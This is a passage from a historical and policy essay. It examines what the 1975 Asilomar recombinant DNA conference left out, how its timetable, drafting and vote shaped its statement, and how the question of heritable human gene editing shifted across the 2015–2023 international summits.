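Genetically modified crops then met fierce resistance, especially outside the United States. Protesters destroyed research plots, consumers organised boycotts, governments restricted American imports, and the dispute reached the World Trade Organization. Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha interpret this resistance as citizens reopening the questions that Asilomar had closed.

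What the 1975 conference left out seems unlikely to fully explain the later protests against genetically modified crops. Nobody had made such a crop in 1975, and many of the later objections were about who owned the seeds and controlled the food supply. Protesters would surely have raised these whatever a group of bacterial geneticists had agreed years earlier. A smaller, more plausible criticism is that the conference gave American regulators a well-developed way of thinking about bacteria in laboratories but nothing comparable for organisms in fields.

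### Patents and commerce

Nobody at the conference mentioned commerce, although several participants knew that it mattered. The subject does not seem to have been ruled out. Stanford had been trying to patent Cohen and Boyer's technique since November 1974, and both men were at the conference. Cobb writes that Berg was "horrified" to find out about the application a few weeks beforehand. Berg's former student John Morrow also knew about it, according to Yi. At least four participants could therefore have told the others.

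Cobb thinks that if news of the patent had come out before or during the conference, the attempt at self-regulation would have looked like a way to get rich quick. He is probably right, though that impression would have been unfair to Berg, who was not one of the inventors and disliked the patent. But the participants were about to advise the world on when it was safe to resume the research, and listeners in 1975 might reasonably have wanted to know that some of them stood to profit if it resumed.

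The commercial possibilities were already known. In 1969 another Stanford student, Peter Lobban, had proposed using bacteria with added genes to mass-produce human hormones. Morrow, Cohen and Boyer brought this closer in 1973, when they put frog DNA into bacteria and found that the bacteria copied it into RNA, a step towards making a protein.

Stanford answered the charge of greed by claiming that a patent would serve safety, because it would help to control how people used the technique. In principle a patent holder can do this by writing conditions into its licences, but Yi finds little evidence that it worked. Boyer helped found the company Genentech in 1976. Several groups raced to clone the insulin gene, and researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the safety rules while doing so.

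That breach exposed a weakness in the organisers' thinking about enforcement. Their draft proposed that a committee at each university certify its laboratories, and that scientists attach the certificate to their grant applications. They conceded that this could not guarantee compliance, but wrote in the *Provisional Statement of the Conference Proceedings* that they expected it to work "if the investigators have reasonable good will". It is sensible to rely on good will among academics who have just agreed to a voluntary pause, but less so when the first group to finish may win a valuable contract.

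The final statement has the same academic tone. Berg and colleagues recorded an agreement that improved, safer bacteria and vectors would be "freely available to all interested investigators". Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic technique three months earlier.

### Means and ends

Weiner summed up the conference as a discussion of "the means, not the ends" of genetic engineering. In GMWatch's account of his work, scientists' meetings from the end of the war to the early 1970s had ranged more widely. If so, the biologists at Asilomar were aware of the larger questions but had stopped asking them in public just as the technique began to work.

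Susan Wright, who wrote *Molecular Politics*, a history of the period, thinks the organisers had a political motive. In an email that appears in Biosafety Now's *spineless again*, she calls the conference "an inherently political event". She argues that the NIH had already decided to develop voluntary safety controls, and that the organisers needed a conference that would support this decision, so they had to exclude the fundamental questions about military, industrial and medical uses.

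The sequence of events fits Wright's account. Berg's committee asked the NIH for an advisory committee in July 1974. The new committee first met straight after the Asilomar conference, and recommended that the NIH use the conference's conclusions as interim guidelines. But the same events would also fit a simpler explanation, that worried scientists wanted safety rules quickly and knew which agency could issue them. Wright infers the motive from the result, whereas Baltimore, in a private letter, gave public health as the reason for leaving weapons out, which suggests a different motive. Wright is also a member of Biosafety Now, which campaigns for tighter control of risky research, though that hardly shows she is wrong.

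Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha argue that scientists, whatever their motives, end up deciding which kinds of regulation a society gets to consider. In their account, scientists first narrow the question to the risks they know best, and the public then has to defer to them as the experts on it. When people raise other concerns, scientists conclude that the public has misunderstood the science, although studies of such disputes have repeatedly found that the critics have different ideas about how to live with the technology.

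They find this attitude in a 2008 *Nature* article in which Berg praised Asilomar for letting geneticists "push research to its limits without endangering public health". They object that this treats research as a right that only a technical danger can restrict, and leaves no room to ask who benefits. Their example is insulin, which some Americans still could not afford 35 years after Genentech first made it with recombinant DNA. Cobb opens his essay by telling insulin users to be grateful for Asilomar, and they can have reason to be grateful even if others cannot afford the drug.

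The argument persuasively explains how a technical question can crowd out a political one. It is weaker as history, because the crowding out did not last. Senator Edward Kennedy soon complained that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private". Over the next few years, Congress and several towns and states argued over bills to control the research, and the NIH added public representatives to its advisory committee. Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha doubt that these few representatives changed much. Still, the public was able to argue about the research within a couple of years, and it did not have to limit itself to Baltimore's question.

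### The case for a narrow question

Alexander Capron, a lawyer who attended the 1975 conference, brought many of its leaders back to Asilomar 25 years later, along with historians, social scientists, ethicists and government officials. By his account in Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), they agreed that the original conference had succeeded "only because the organizers had deliberately narrowed the questions" to safety. Capron did not recommend doing the same for gene editing, where he thought the line between basic research and treating patients had almost disappeared.

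There is good reason to believe the veterans about why the 1975 conference succeeded, because the participants had little time and, as Cobb points out, one limited aim that a vote could settle. The 50th-anniversary meeting covered far more subjects and ended with 27 separate documents. But the veterans were judging their own work, and "succeeded" here means that they reached an agreement. Someone who thinks they agreed on the wrong question would not count that as success.

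The organisers could have kept the vote narrow and still added a paragraph to the statement listing the matters they had not considered and suggesting who should take them up. They came close to this with large-scale use, which they flagged as a future problem. They did nothing similar for weapons, although Baltimore was writing to the arms control agency in the same week that the Academy approved the statement. Such a paragraph would not have endangered the vote, and readers would have known that the conference had not cleared the technology of every risk.

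Defenders can also point out that nobody has traced an epidemic to an escaped recombinant bacterium in the half-century since the conference. That may mean the barriers worked, or the danger was small to begin with, as Anderson's evidence about the laboratory strain suggested at the time. Either way, we can use this record to judge how well the participants dealt with the hazard they chose, but not whether they were right to leave out the others.

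### Which omissions count as dropped risks

People knew about all four hazards in 1975, and participants or obvious candidates for an invitation could have raised them. Weapons, human genetic engineering and patents were not discussed, and deliberate release came up only by implication. The four hazards differ in whether later decisions relied on the gap in the discussion.

The risk of biological weapons did not drop out of consideration when the conference left it off the agenda. The organisers asked the government about the Biological Weapons Convention within three months, and the United States officially stated its position the following year. The Soviet weapons programme violated the treaty and did not depend on what the conference discussed or omitted. The conference left weapons to the treaty as a division of labour, though the organisers deserve some criticism for checking the treaty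 only afterwards.

Human genetic engineering also fails the test. The 1976 guidelines set out how to contain laboratory experiments, and it is hard to name a rule from the following decade that treated the genetic alteration of people as settled because Asilomar had left it out. The organisers postponed the question at a time when nobody could genetically alter people.

Deliberate release is a borderline case of a dropped risk. The NIH banned it in 1976, so officials had not forgotten the hazard. But the guidelines kept the conference's focus on laboratory barriers, and more than ten years later they still lacked conditions for whole plants and animals. If the conference had asked for a way to assess releases, as well as for more research on how bacteria survive, regulators might have had a method ready when companies came to them with crops.

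Commerce is the strongest candidate for a dropped risk, though an unusual one, since the danger was that money would weaken the precautions against other hazards. The NIH had no power to bind private companies, so its guidelines covered only laboratories that it ran or funded. A company that paid for its own research could legally ignore them, and Genentech was founded the year they came out. Only Congress could have closed this gap, but the conference participants could have told Congress about it. They had a motive not to, because, as Cobb writes, they accepted rules of their own partly for fear that the federal government would impose harsher ones.

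## How timetable, drafting and voting shaped the 1975 statement

The organisers settled most of the Asilomar timetable five months before the conference. According to Fredrickson, they left a planning meeting at MIT on 10 September 1974 with a nearly complete format and chairmen for three working groups, each of which was to bring a finished report. Richard Novick's group covered plasmids and phages (viruses that infect bacteria), Aaron Shatkin's covered animal viruses, and Donald Brown's covered DNA from higher organisms.

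The National Academy of Sciences programme has only two slots for policy before the last morning. Harold Green spoke straight after lunch on Monday, and the other three lawyers had Wednesday evening from 7.30. Thursday morning is listed as "Discussion and adoption of conference statement", so participants were due to adopt a text that nobody had yet written.

### Three days of science

Dworkin, one of the lawyers, recalls that when participants asked about policy, the chairs ignored them, ruled them out of order or told them to wait until Wednesday night. The one exception was that speakers kept saying it was crucial to avoid outside control.

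Beginning with the science made sense. Fredrickson points out that the participants came from several specialities, each with its own techniques and jargon, and each group suspected strangers of wanting to restrict its work. Participants could hardly rate the danger of experiments they didn't understand.

The technical sessions also produced the week's most useful idea, biological containment, which meant using weakened bacteria and weakened carriers of foreign DNA. Sydney Brenner led a discussion of it on Tuesday afternoon. The idea was not completely new, but a group of phage specialists worked late that night and by morning had designed a safer carrier on paper. An extra day on law and ethics would probably not have produced that design.

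The timetable gave the participants little practice at making policy together. Berg told them on Monday that the organisers had no experience of how to reach a decision. They also could not learn what outsiders thought, because the journalists had agreed to file no stories until the conference ended.

### What happened to the working groups' reports

On Tuesday morning, Novick's group presented a long scheme for classifying and monitoring experiments. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate from Stanford, feared that its recommendations would end up "crystallizing into legislation". Ephraim Anderson asked the group's members to raise their hands if they had handled germs that cause epidemics, and they admitted that they had too little experience. James Watson then called for ending the pause without adopting the report's categories, and Maxine Singer demanded to know what had changed in six months.

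Fredrickson thinks the report contained more than the participants could absorb. It included calculations of how unlikely the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was to become dangerous, but the debate moved too fast for anyone to reflect on them. Participants may have overestimated the hazard from this strain because they lacked time.

Shatkin's group had not realised its report was due, and wrote it after dinner on the Sunday before the conference. Seven people signed it, including Bishop and Jackson. They thought most experiments joining animal-virus DNA to bacterial carriers could go ahead under the National Cancer Institute's existing rules for moderate-risk tumour viruses.

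Andrew Lewis refused to sign and explained why on a separate page, which begins "I disagree with certain aspects of the written statement". He accepted moderate-risk laboratories, but only once safer carriers existed. The group's amended report endorsed both physical and biological containment. It had eight signatures, which is consistent with Lewis joining the original seven signers.

Lewis's condition also survived the drafting. In the final statement, Berg and colleagues allowed these experiments "only" with bacteria and carriers that had "demonstrably restricted growth capabilities outside the laboratory". The main exception was for purified pieces of viral DNA that did not cause tumours. Lewis had begun the week alone in his view and got nearly everything he asked for. It must have helped that he wanted one condition, which a drafter could write in a single clause, and that Brenner's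 session had just made safer carriers look achievable.

Brown's group was less successful. On Wednesday it put all "shotgun" experiments, in which a carrier may pick up any piece of a higher organism's DNA, in the highest of its three hazard classes. This dismayed the researchers who would have needed scarce high-containment laboratories. That night the organisers wrote a draft that put DNA from warm-blooded animals in the middle class and most other DNA from higher organisms in the lowest.

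### The lawyers' evening

The three lawyers had twenty minutes each. Daniel Singer praised the scientists for taking responsibility, but reminded them that the public paid for their research and would want a say. Alexander Capron said the conference was like an ordinary technical meeting and called this "counter-phobic behavior", apparently meaning that the scientists were busying themselves with science to avoid what frightened them.

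Dworkin spoke last. He told the participants that courts might hold them liable if their work injured anyone, and explained negligence, strict liability (liability without fault) and workers' compensation. He also suggested in passing that the Secretary of Labor might have the final say over the rules for their research. He thought a legal audience would have found all this elementary, but the scientists found it "novel, shocking, and frightening". He advised them to err on the side of regulating themselves too strictly if they wanted to keep outsiders away, but many took him for an enemy of the research.

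The next day several of the drafters told Dworkin that the legal discussion had greatly affected their thinking and the statement. Dworkin is not a neutral source on his own influence, but Fredrickson, who used the tape recordings and interviewed participants, also writes that the lawyers' predictions made the scientists unite and convinced the organisers that their text had to be definitive.

The lawyers' effect is harder to find in the text itself. Neither the draft nor the final statement mentions liability. Both recommend that laboratories warn their staff of the hazards, train them for emergencies and monitor their health, but a safety officer would advise this as readily as a cautious employer's lawyer. The organisers also relaxed the rules for shotgun experiments on the same night that the lawyers supposedly frightened them. The lawyers probably did more to strengthen the organisers'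 resolve to get firm rules adopted than to change any particular rule.

Dworkin also complains that the organisers delayed the lawyers' talks until they "could have little impact". This is hard to reconcile with what the drafters told him, unless he meant impact on the choice of subjects. By Wednesday night the lawyers could not have added a subject to the agenda, but they were the last speakers the five organisers heard before finishing the draft. Scientists outnumbered the lawyers by about 35 to one, so the lawyers would have lost any vote, but to influence the draft they only had to worry the five organisers writing it.

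Self-interest mattered at least as much as timing. Dworkin described a danger to the listeners' own careers and finances. If an ecologist had spent the same twenty minutes describing damage to other people's farmland, the organisers might have agreed but left their draft unchanged.

### The vote on Thursday morning

The participants received the draft, the *Provisional Statement of the Conference Proceedings*, at 8.30 on Thursday. Dworkin put its length at 2,500 words. Discussion began at nine and had to end by noon, which allowed an average of about 77 seconds for each of the 140 scientists.

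Berg wanted to reach agreement informally, without voting on each paragraph. Brenner forced a vote by proposing a sentence: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." An overwhelming majority raised their hands. Berg then declared general agreement that some experiments should go ahead and others should not.

The discussion became disorderly when it reached the containment levels for particular experiments. Dworkin writes that people proposed amendments so quickly that it was difficult, if not impossible, to write them down. People who asked for a repetition or more discussion were told that the meeting had to finish by noon, and that the wording need not be perfect because this was not a "legal" document. Lederberg complained that the organisers had "railroaded" the group. Others complained too, although Dworkin writes that nobody else did. Fredrickson reports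 that someone cried out that his working group's careful statement had "been prostituted", and Stanley Cohen also objected.

When the first lunch bell rang, Berg asked who favoured the text as a provisional statement. Cohen protested loudly that he could not support something without seeing its wording. One observer counted "somewhere about four hands" against. Fredrickson names five opponents: Lederberg, Watson, Cohen, Waclaw Szybalski of the University of Wisconsin and Philippe Kourilsky. Watson and Cohen had signed the 1974 letter that started the pause.

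Only five out of 140 voted against the statement, but the result overstates how convinced the others were. Anderson, one of the fiercest critics in the room, voted in favour. He explained in 1990 that he "hadn't had time to consider all the issues" and so could not be completely negative. Others may have reasoned the same way, and no published tally shows how many abstained.

There is little sign, though, that the rush kept a hazard out of the statement. Watson wanted fewer restrictions, Lederberg had worried about legislation, and Cohen objected to the procedure. With another day to argue, the participants might have adopted weaker rules.

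The clearest omission from the final statement was the draft's fifth section, a model for how universities could certify their laboratories. Shatkin's group had also wanted institutional committees to certify in writing that researchers would follow the guidelines. In *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues explain that they left the section out because the participants had not discussed it and it mainly suited American institutions, though they also claim there that the participants debated every section. They sent the Academy a separate outline for monitoring compliance, but the statement other scientists read had no such system.

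### What changed after the vote

Cohen had good reason to worry about the wording, because the organisers left Asilomar with permission to redraft the text in light of the discussion, the votes and any later written comments. Berg and colleagues had a new version by 15 April, and the Academy's reviewers approved the final one on 20 May.

| Subject | Draft of 27 February | Statement of 20 May |
|---|---|---|
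| Levels of containment | Three | Four |
| High-risk viruses and other dangerous germs | High-risk viruses allowed under high containment | Germs in the three highest official hazard classes deferred |
| Organisms likely to make a toxin | Allowed under high containment | Work with toxin genes deferred |
| Ecological effects | Not mentioned by name | Help to define three of the four levels |
| General advice | "Utmost caution" | "Considerable caution" |
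| Checking that laboratories comply | Model for university committees | Omitted |

The participants had agreed in principle that some experiments should wait, so the organisers had grounds for adding deferrals. But nobody at Asilomar voted on the final list.

The change on ecology is the most surprising. Brown's group had warned on Wednesday that foreign DNA might change a bacterium's "ecological range", but the organisers left this out of their overnight draft. They did mention disease in other species and ask whether free DNA could infect animals or plants, but the draft's stated aim covered only laboratory workers and society at large. In the final statement, Berg and colleagues added animals and plants to that aim and named "ecological disruption" as a hazard. It is unclear whether these additions came from the floor, later letters or the organisers' own second thoughts.

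The private redraft by five people restored a hazard that a tired committee had left out overnight. Working in private, the organisers could equally have removed a hazard, and most participants could not have checked the result against an agreed text. The organisers had also decided not to publish the proceedings, and proposed that the Academy forbid copying or distribution of the tapes. That left the statement as the main public record of the conference's conclusions.

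### From show of hands to federal rules

The NIH's advisory committee adopted its interim rules for federally supported laboratories on 28 February, the day after the vote. It had to use the provisional statement because the organisers had not yet written the final one. Eleven of its thirteen members, counting the executive secretary, are on Fredrickson's list of people who attended Asilomar. One of them was Szybalski, who had voted against the statement.

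The committee then took ten months over its own version. A subcommittee under David Hogness, another signatory of the 1974 letter, wrote a draft, which the full committee revised in July 1975. The revised draft drew many critical letters, most complaining that the proposed rules were too lax, and a second subcommittee rewrote the text. In December the members spent two days comparing all three versions line by line and voting on each item. Participants at Asilomar had asked for this kind of scrutiny but had run out of time for it.

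Novick's report also benefited from the slower process. It had overwhelmed the participants on Tuesday morning, but Fredrickson writes that it later served as a template for the committee's recommendations. The NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976 and did not substantively relax the Asilomar restrictions until the end of 1978. A committee of French experts used the conference's recommendations to set its own safety limits.

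### Dworkin's "expert town meeting"

In his 1978 article Dworkin compared Asilomar to a New England town meeting of the seventeenth or eighteenth century. The participants had assigned roommates, ate together at fixed hours and had little reason to leave the grounds. He argued that people living so closely in the old towns wanted peace above all, so they let the selectmen (the town's officers) make proposals and then approved them. The organisers had the selectmen's role at Asilomar. The comparison explains the lopsided vote well, but it is slightly too generous to the organisers, because townspeople elected their selectmen and the organisers, as Dworkin says, were self-appointed.

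Dworkin did not think the scientists had behaved badly. They had stopped their own work, warned the public, invited critics and the press, and risked their colleagues' anger, and he doubted that any of them was better off for it. He thought the complaint that they had failed to involve the "general public" was unfair, because nobody had worked out how to do that properly. He exaggerated their sacrifice when he wrote of a two-year moratorium, since only seven months passed between the 1974 letter and the vote to resume. But his general point holds, because scientists who cared only about their own research would have kept quiet in 1974.

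However, he found the expert town meeting "exciting, but ultimately unsatisfactory" as an institution. His main complaint was that it had no legal power. This complaint seems overstated, since the conference's text became interim federal policy in a day, although the NIH was free to reject it. He also thought that giving such meetings legal power would be a serious mistake. The agreement at Asilomar was partly an illusion, because the strongest opponents had stayed away, and experts in biology had no special competence in economics, ethics or administration. In his words, the participants reacted "to law with fear, to language with contempt, and to ethics with tolerant disregard". Even if they regulated themselves honestly, they could never disprove the charge that they were protecting their own interests.

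Dworkin's more serious objection was that the conference came too late. By February 1975 the technique existed and scientists were excited about it, so the question of whether anyone should use it at all "never surfaced". Yet he also wrote that he could hardly imagine any policy meeting taking place earlier in a technology's development. If so, better scheduling could not have solved the problem. Even if the organisers had put all four lawyers on the programme for Monday morning, most participants would still have come to Asilomar hoping to restart their experiments.

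## How the question changed across the germline editing summits

Biologists asked early on whether anyone should use heritable editing at all, a question Dworkin had found missing at Asilomar. Between 2015 and 2023 they published four answers, and each amounted to "not now". The conditions for allowing it changed over that period, as did who would judge whether they had been met.

| Meeting | Conveners | Who wrote the text | Position on heritable editing |
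|---|---|---|---|
| Napa, January 2015 | Five Californian scientists | 18 authors, 2 of them non-scientists | "Strongly discourage" it while discussion goes on |
| Washington, December 2015 | US, British and Chinese academies | 12 organisers, 2 of them from law or ethics | Irresponsible without safety and "broad societal consensus" |
| Hong Kong, November 2018 | US, British and Hong Kong academies | 14 organisers, 4 of them from law, ethics or politics | Still irresponsible, but time for a "translational pathway" to trials |
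| London, March 2023 | British and US academies, The World Academy of Sciences | 17 organisers, 6 of them in jobs outside science and medicine | "Remains unacceptable at this time" |

The three summit statements gave only the organisers' conclusions. The audience did not vote on them, whereas Berg had allowed a hurried show of hands in 1975.

### A bioethics workshop in Napa

In October 2014 Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor, received an email headed "Invitation: Bioethics Workshop". Jennifer Doudna of the University of California, Berkeley, and four colleagues had signed it. Doudna was one of the inventors of CRISPR-Cas9, a cheap and accurate tool for cutting DNA at chosen points. The five proposed a one-day workshop in Napa Valley on the bioethical issues raised by "the explosion in new genomic editing methods", as Greely recalls in Stanford Law School's *Of Science, CRISPR-Cas9, and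 Asilomar*.

The group met on 24 January 2015. Everyone there worked in the United States, and Berg and Baltimore had taken part in Asilomar. Eighteen people signed the resulting article in *Science* that March, including two who had missed the meeting. By Greely's count, only he and Alta Charo, a law professor at the University of Wisconsin, were not scientists. The signatories declared their commercial interests, which nobody had done at Asilomar. Doudna, for example, had co-founded two gene-editing companies.

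The invitation covered every use of gene editing, but the article was almost entirely about heritable changes in humans. Greely thought this was the wrong priority. He expected the largest effects to come from editing other species, for example to create mosquitoes that no longer carry disease or algae that make fuel. He admits he "did not win that argument" in Napa. On the day the article came out, *Science* also published a paper on a "gene drive", a method of spreading a chosen gene quickly through a whole wild population.

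He suggests two reasons why heritable editing took priority: it was very controversial, and some people felt that scientists had promised never to try it, when that promise was easy to keep. *Limits of Responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2015) adds a more immediate reason: the group was responding to rumours, later confirmed, that researchers in China had tried CRISPR on human embryos. The neglect of other species lasted only until 2016, when the US academies published a separate report on gene drives.

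Greely also doubted that many people would need heritable editing. Couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can usually have several embryos tested and implant a healthy one. That fails only if every embryo would inherit the disease, as when both parents have cystic fibrosis, and few couples are in that position. He wrote that anyone who tried to make an edited baby without at least a decade of preliminary research would have to be "criminally reckless, or insane", and somebody did it less than four years later.

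### Washington and "broad societal consensus"

The first summit opened on 1 December 2015. Four of the twelve members of its organising committee had signed the Napa article: Baltimore, who chaired the committee, Berg, Doudna and George Daley, a stem-cell scientist in Boston. The two members from outside science and medicine were Françoise Baylis, a Canadian philosopher, and Pilar Ossorio, a professor of law and bioethics. The National Academies, the American hosts, planned to invite experts from countries with significant gene-editing research under way or about to start. Inviting them made sense because they understood the technique, but they were a poor guide to what the rest of the world thought of it.

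Still, the programme was far broader than Asilomar's. The National Academies' final agenda, *International Summit on Human Gene Editing* (2015), allotted almost eight hours to ethics, equity, governance and national perspectives, and just under seven to the science and its applications. Roughly a third of the 48 speakers and discussants came from law, ethics, history, social science or advocacy. The audience had nearly five hours for comments, spread over nine slots.

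The programme also included critics. Marcy Darnovsky runs the Center for Genetics and Society, an American advocacy group that opposes heritable editing, and spoke on the first afternoon. She shared a panel with the theologian Hille Haker, Sharon Terry of the patients' group Genetic Alliance, and John Harris, a British philosopher much friendlier to the technology.

A draft agenda from October, also by the National Academies, has blunter headings for the last morning than the final programme. "Societal Implications II (Equity/Access/Race/Gender)" became "Interrogating Equity", and "Governance - Dual Use/Ownership/Commercialization" became "Governance, Regulation, and Control". The new titles may have made race, gender, weapons and money less visible to anyone skimming the programme, but they are weak evidence that anybody kept those topics out. The six speakers in the two sessions stayed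 the same, and the organisers lengthened the governance talks from 30 minutes to 45, taking the time from the audience's comments.

*On Human Gene Editing* (2015), the National Academies' concluding statement from that year's summit, endorsed basic research, including on human embryos, provided that nobody used edited embryos to start a pregnancy. The organisers thought existing regulators could handle somatic editing, which changes a patient's body cells and is not inherited. They listed six problems with heritable editing. Some were technical, such as cuts in the wrong place and embryos in which only some cells carry the edit. Others were about society: rich people buying enhancements, governments coercing parents, and the question of whether humans should deliberately alter their own evolution.

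They then said it would be irresponsible to proceed "unless and until" scientists had resolved the safety issues and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application".

The second condition nominally gave people outside science a say, but the organisers never defined it. They noted that all nations share the human genome, which suggests a worldwide consensus, but also that each nation regulates its own territory. Under a strict reading, a large minority anywhere could block the technology, while under a loose one, a favourable opinion poll in a single country might be enough. The condition also applied to each "proposed application", so society would judge one disease at a time and might never face the general question of whether to allow germline editing. Darnovsky (2015) noticed how much room this left, writing in *Human gene editing is a social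 and political matter* that the organisers had explicitly left "the door unlocked".

### The 2017 report

The academies had meanwhile set up a separate committee, with Charo as one of its two chairs, to study the subject in depth. According to the Innovative Genomics Institute, Doudna's research centre, the committee would gather views from researchers, doctors, policymakers and the public, and write a framework that any country could adopt.

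The committee's February 2017 report concluded that regulators might one day permit trials of heritable editing if the trials aimed to prevent a serious disease, had no reasonable alternative and were under strict oversight. The committee wanted continuing public participation, but it did not require societal consensus, which twelve organisers had made a condition fourteen months earlier after three days of discussion. A regulator could therefore apply the report's criteria without waiting for consensus.

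The 2017 committee had good reason to prefer criteria. A regulator can check whether a disease is serious or whether the parents have another option, but can't easily check whether a society has reached agreement. But the criteria replaced a condition about whether to proceed with conditions about how to proceed.

### Hong Kong and the twins

On 25 November 2018, two days before the second summit, news broke that He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, had edited human embryos and that twin girls had been born. He had tried to disable CCR5, a gene that HIV uses to infect cells. He was already due to speak at the summit. The National Academies' *Second International Summit on Human Genome Editing* (2019) explains that the organisers had invited him because of earlier work and did not know about the pregnancy. They met the evening before the summit and decided to let him speak, but in a separate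 slot.

More than 500 people attended, and a Beijing news site's stream drew 1.8 million viewers. He Jiankui told the audience that another woman was pregnant with an edited embryo. Participants objected that he had worked in secret, that the parents had not given proper informed consent, and that there were easier ways to avoid HIV. Baltimore called the affair "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community". A Chinese court later sent He to prison.

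The organisers' first response already showed how far the question had moved. The National Academies' *Statement from the Organizing Committee on Reported Human Embryo Genome Editing* (2018) started from the criteria under which trials "could be deemed permissible" and cited the 2017 report as an example of guidance. Campaigners instead started from the 2015 text, writing in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Civil society statement to the organizers of the Second International Summit* (2018) that He Jiankui had violated "a key provision" of it, the requirement for broad societal consensus.

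The fourteen organisers had not been sure they would issue a new statement only three years after the last one, but after the outcry over the twins, Doudna said, "We had to". The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) condemned He's work and said that any clinical use "remains irresponsible at this time". It also said it was "time to define a rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards trials, meaning an agreed set of steps from the laboratory to patients.

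The pathway would need standards for laboratory evidence and accurate editing, tests of practitioners' competence, enforceable rules of professional behaviour, and partnerships with patients. None of these bears on whether anybody should edit embryos. The organisers did ask for "attention to societal effects" and an international forum for public dialogue, but wrote that public acceptability would probably vary from place to place. Even their summary of the 2015 statement left out the consensus condition. (The official proceedings, published two months later, put it back.)

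The organisers had probably been moving towards a clinical pathway since 2017, although the timing made their support for one look like a reward for He Jiankui. Daley (2018) made the case at the summit itself in a slide talk, *Genome Editing: Pathways to Translation*. Daley accepted that the risks were still too unclear to proceed, but argued that if scientists and the public could settle the difficult issues, a clear clinical pathway might be morally imperative and would help prevent irresponsible work.

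Isabelle Bartram of the Gen-ethical Network, a German group that opposes heritable editing, points out in the Center for Genetics and Society's *"Whether" or never* that the existing guidance never specified how much risk was acceptable. He Jiankui apparently judged the technique precise enough. Bartram uses this to criticize the academies, but it also supports Daley, since a numerical standard would have been harder for him to dismiss.

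Daley's argument gives less support for starting on the pathway immediately. At the same summit, Jennifer Merchant moderated a panel on seven jurisdictions, including China, India, France and Japan, and observed that all seven prohibited germline editing for reproduction. The organisers were therefore proposing a route to trials that none of the seven would allow. Hurlbut, also speaking at the summit, urged institutions to listen to religious groups and learn from dissent.

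The committee's membership may also have mattered. In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists called in *Nature* for a worldwide moratorium on heritable editing. Four of them, Baylis, Berg, Eric Lander and Ernst-Ludwig Winnacker, had helped write the 2015 statement, but none was on the 2018 committee. This doesn't show that anyone removed them for their views, because committees rotate and He's experiment may have persuaded some of them that a moratorium was necessary. But a committee that included them would probably have argued longer over the word "pathway".

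### The 2020 commission

The British and American academies next appointed an international commission to work out what the pathway would involve. In September 2020 it published demanding laboratory and clinical criteria and concluded that nobody had met them. According to the National Academies' *Third International Summit on Human Genome Editing* (2023), the commission described the ethical and social issues that a country would need to debate first, but did not judge whether a safe and effective method should be permitted.

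Bartram, citing the Alliance for Humane Biotechnology, another campaign group, objects that this separation decides the answer in advance. Once experts have settled how to do something safely, people who object on other grounds have fewer chances to stop it. The worry is reasonable, though the commission's strict criteria may have slowed germline editing more than they helped it, and its members said what they had left undecided.

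The harder problem was that nobody else had clearly taken responsibility for the decision. A World Health Organization committee worked on the subject between 2019 and 2021, but its task was governance and oversight. Both bodies expected countries to debate whether to allow heritable editing, but neither could make them do it. Of all the omissions in this series, this comes closest to a dropped risk, because a convener had declared the question to be somebody else's and the work on how to proceed continued without an answer.

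### London

The third summit met at the Francis Crick Institute on 6–8 March 2023 with a noticeably different committee, chaired by the British developmental biologist Robin Lovell-Badge. He, Baltimore and Daley were the only people to serve on all three committees. Baylis and Charo returned. The newcomers included a health economist, a political scientist, the director of a Dutch umbrella body for patients, and geneticists or doctors from Ghana, Tanzania and South Africa. The 2015 committee had nobody from Africa, Latin America or India.

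The organisers moved heritable editing to the last day, except for a 25-minute session on the first morning about how China had changed its rules after the He affair, according to the official programme (National Academies, 2023). That afternoon included 200 minutes on sickle cell disease, a painful inherited blood disorder. The second day was mostly about somatic treatments, their prices and how to regulate them.

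On Wednesday, seven speakers shared a 90-minute slot that covered both the session "Are there compelling reasons for heritable human genome editing?" and one on public engagement. The program then gave 220 minutes to techniques for editing eggs, sperm and embryos.

The organisers made the title of that session clearer late in planning. The Center for Genetics and Society's *The Next Gene Editing Summit Begins to Come into Focus* describes an earlier schedule that had 35 minutes on reproductive options and genetic lineage in different cultures, and no session that openly asked whether heritable editing was justified. In Washington, by contrast, the headings had become vaguer between the draft and final programme.

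The three speakers took the question seriously. Tina Rulli, a philosopher at the University of California, Davis, argued that heritable editing cures nobody, because without it there would be no sick child to treat. Parents use it to create a healthy child, but they could instead test embryos, use donated eggs or sperm, or adopt. She thought heritable editing had too little social value to justify the risks of researching it.

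César Palacios-González, an ethicist at Oxford, replied that the order of events matters. If doctors decide to edit after an embryo already exists, editing may be the only way for that particular child to be healthy, which makes it more like a treatment. His reply works only for parents who would implant that embryo anyway, because parents who could as easily implant another one are still making the choice Rulli described.

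Ephrat Levy-Lahad, an Israeli geneticist, asked what would happen if editing became safe. She suggested that countries that highly value having biological children might then find compelling reasons to change their laws. If she is right, one country could reach "broad societal consensus" even if its neighbour never does.

At the end, Lovell-Badge read out the organisers' conclusions. According to the Royal Society's *Statement from the Organising Committee of the Third International Summit* (2023), heritable editing "remains unacceptable at this time", and public debate was important for resolving "whether this technology should be used". The organisers no longer called for a pathway, but they wanted basic research on editing embryos to continue. They listed reasonable safety and efficacy, legal approval, and rigorous oversight as minimum conditions. They did not include consensus, though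 they noted that societal discussion had not concluded.

The Center for Genetics and Society's *Dispatch from the Gene Editing Summit* welcomed the word "whether" as a significant change, although the group had predicted that the event would lead participants towards "how" rather than "whether". It also noted that the requirement for legal approval might not hold back much in Britain, where, by its account, Lovell-Badge was leading an effort to lift the ban. "Unacceptable" sounds firmer than the "irresponsible" of 2015 and 2018, but the 2015 conditions were stricter, because a parliament can legalise something that much of the public still opposes.

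### The case for talking about somatic treatment

According to the Center for Genetics and Society, Lovell-Badge openly intended to give heritable editing less attention. He had reasons besides avoiding a repeat of Hong Kong, since no country explicitly permitted heritable editing, while a CRISPR treatment for sickle cell disease was close to approval in Europe and the United States.

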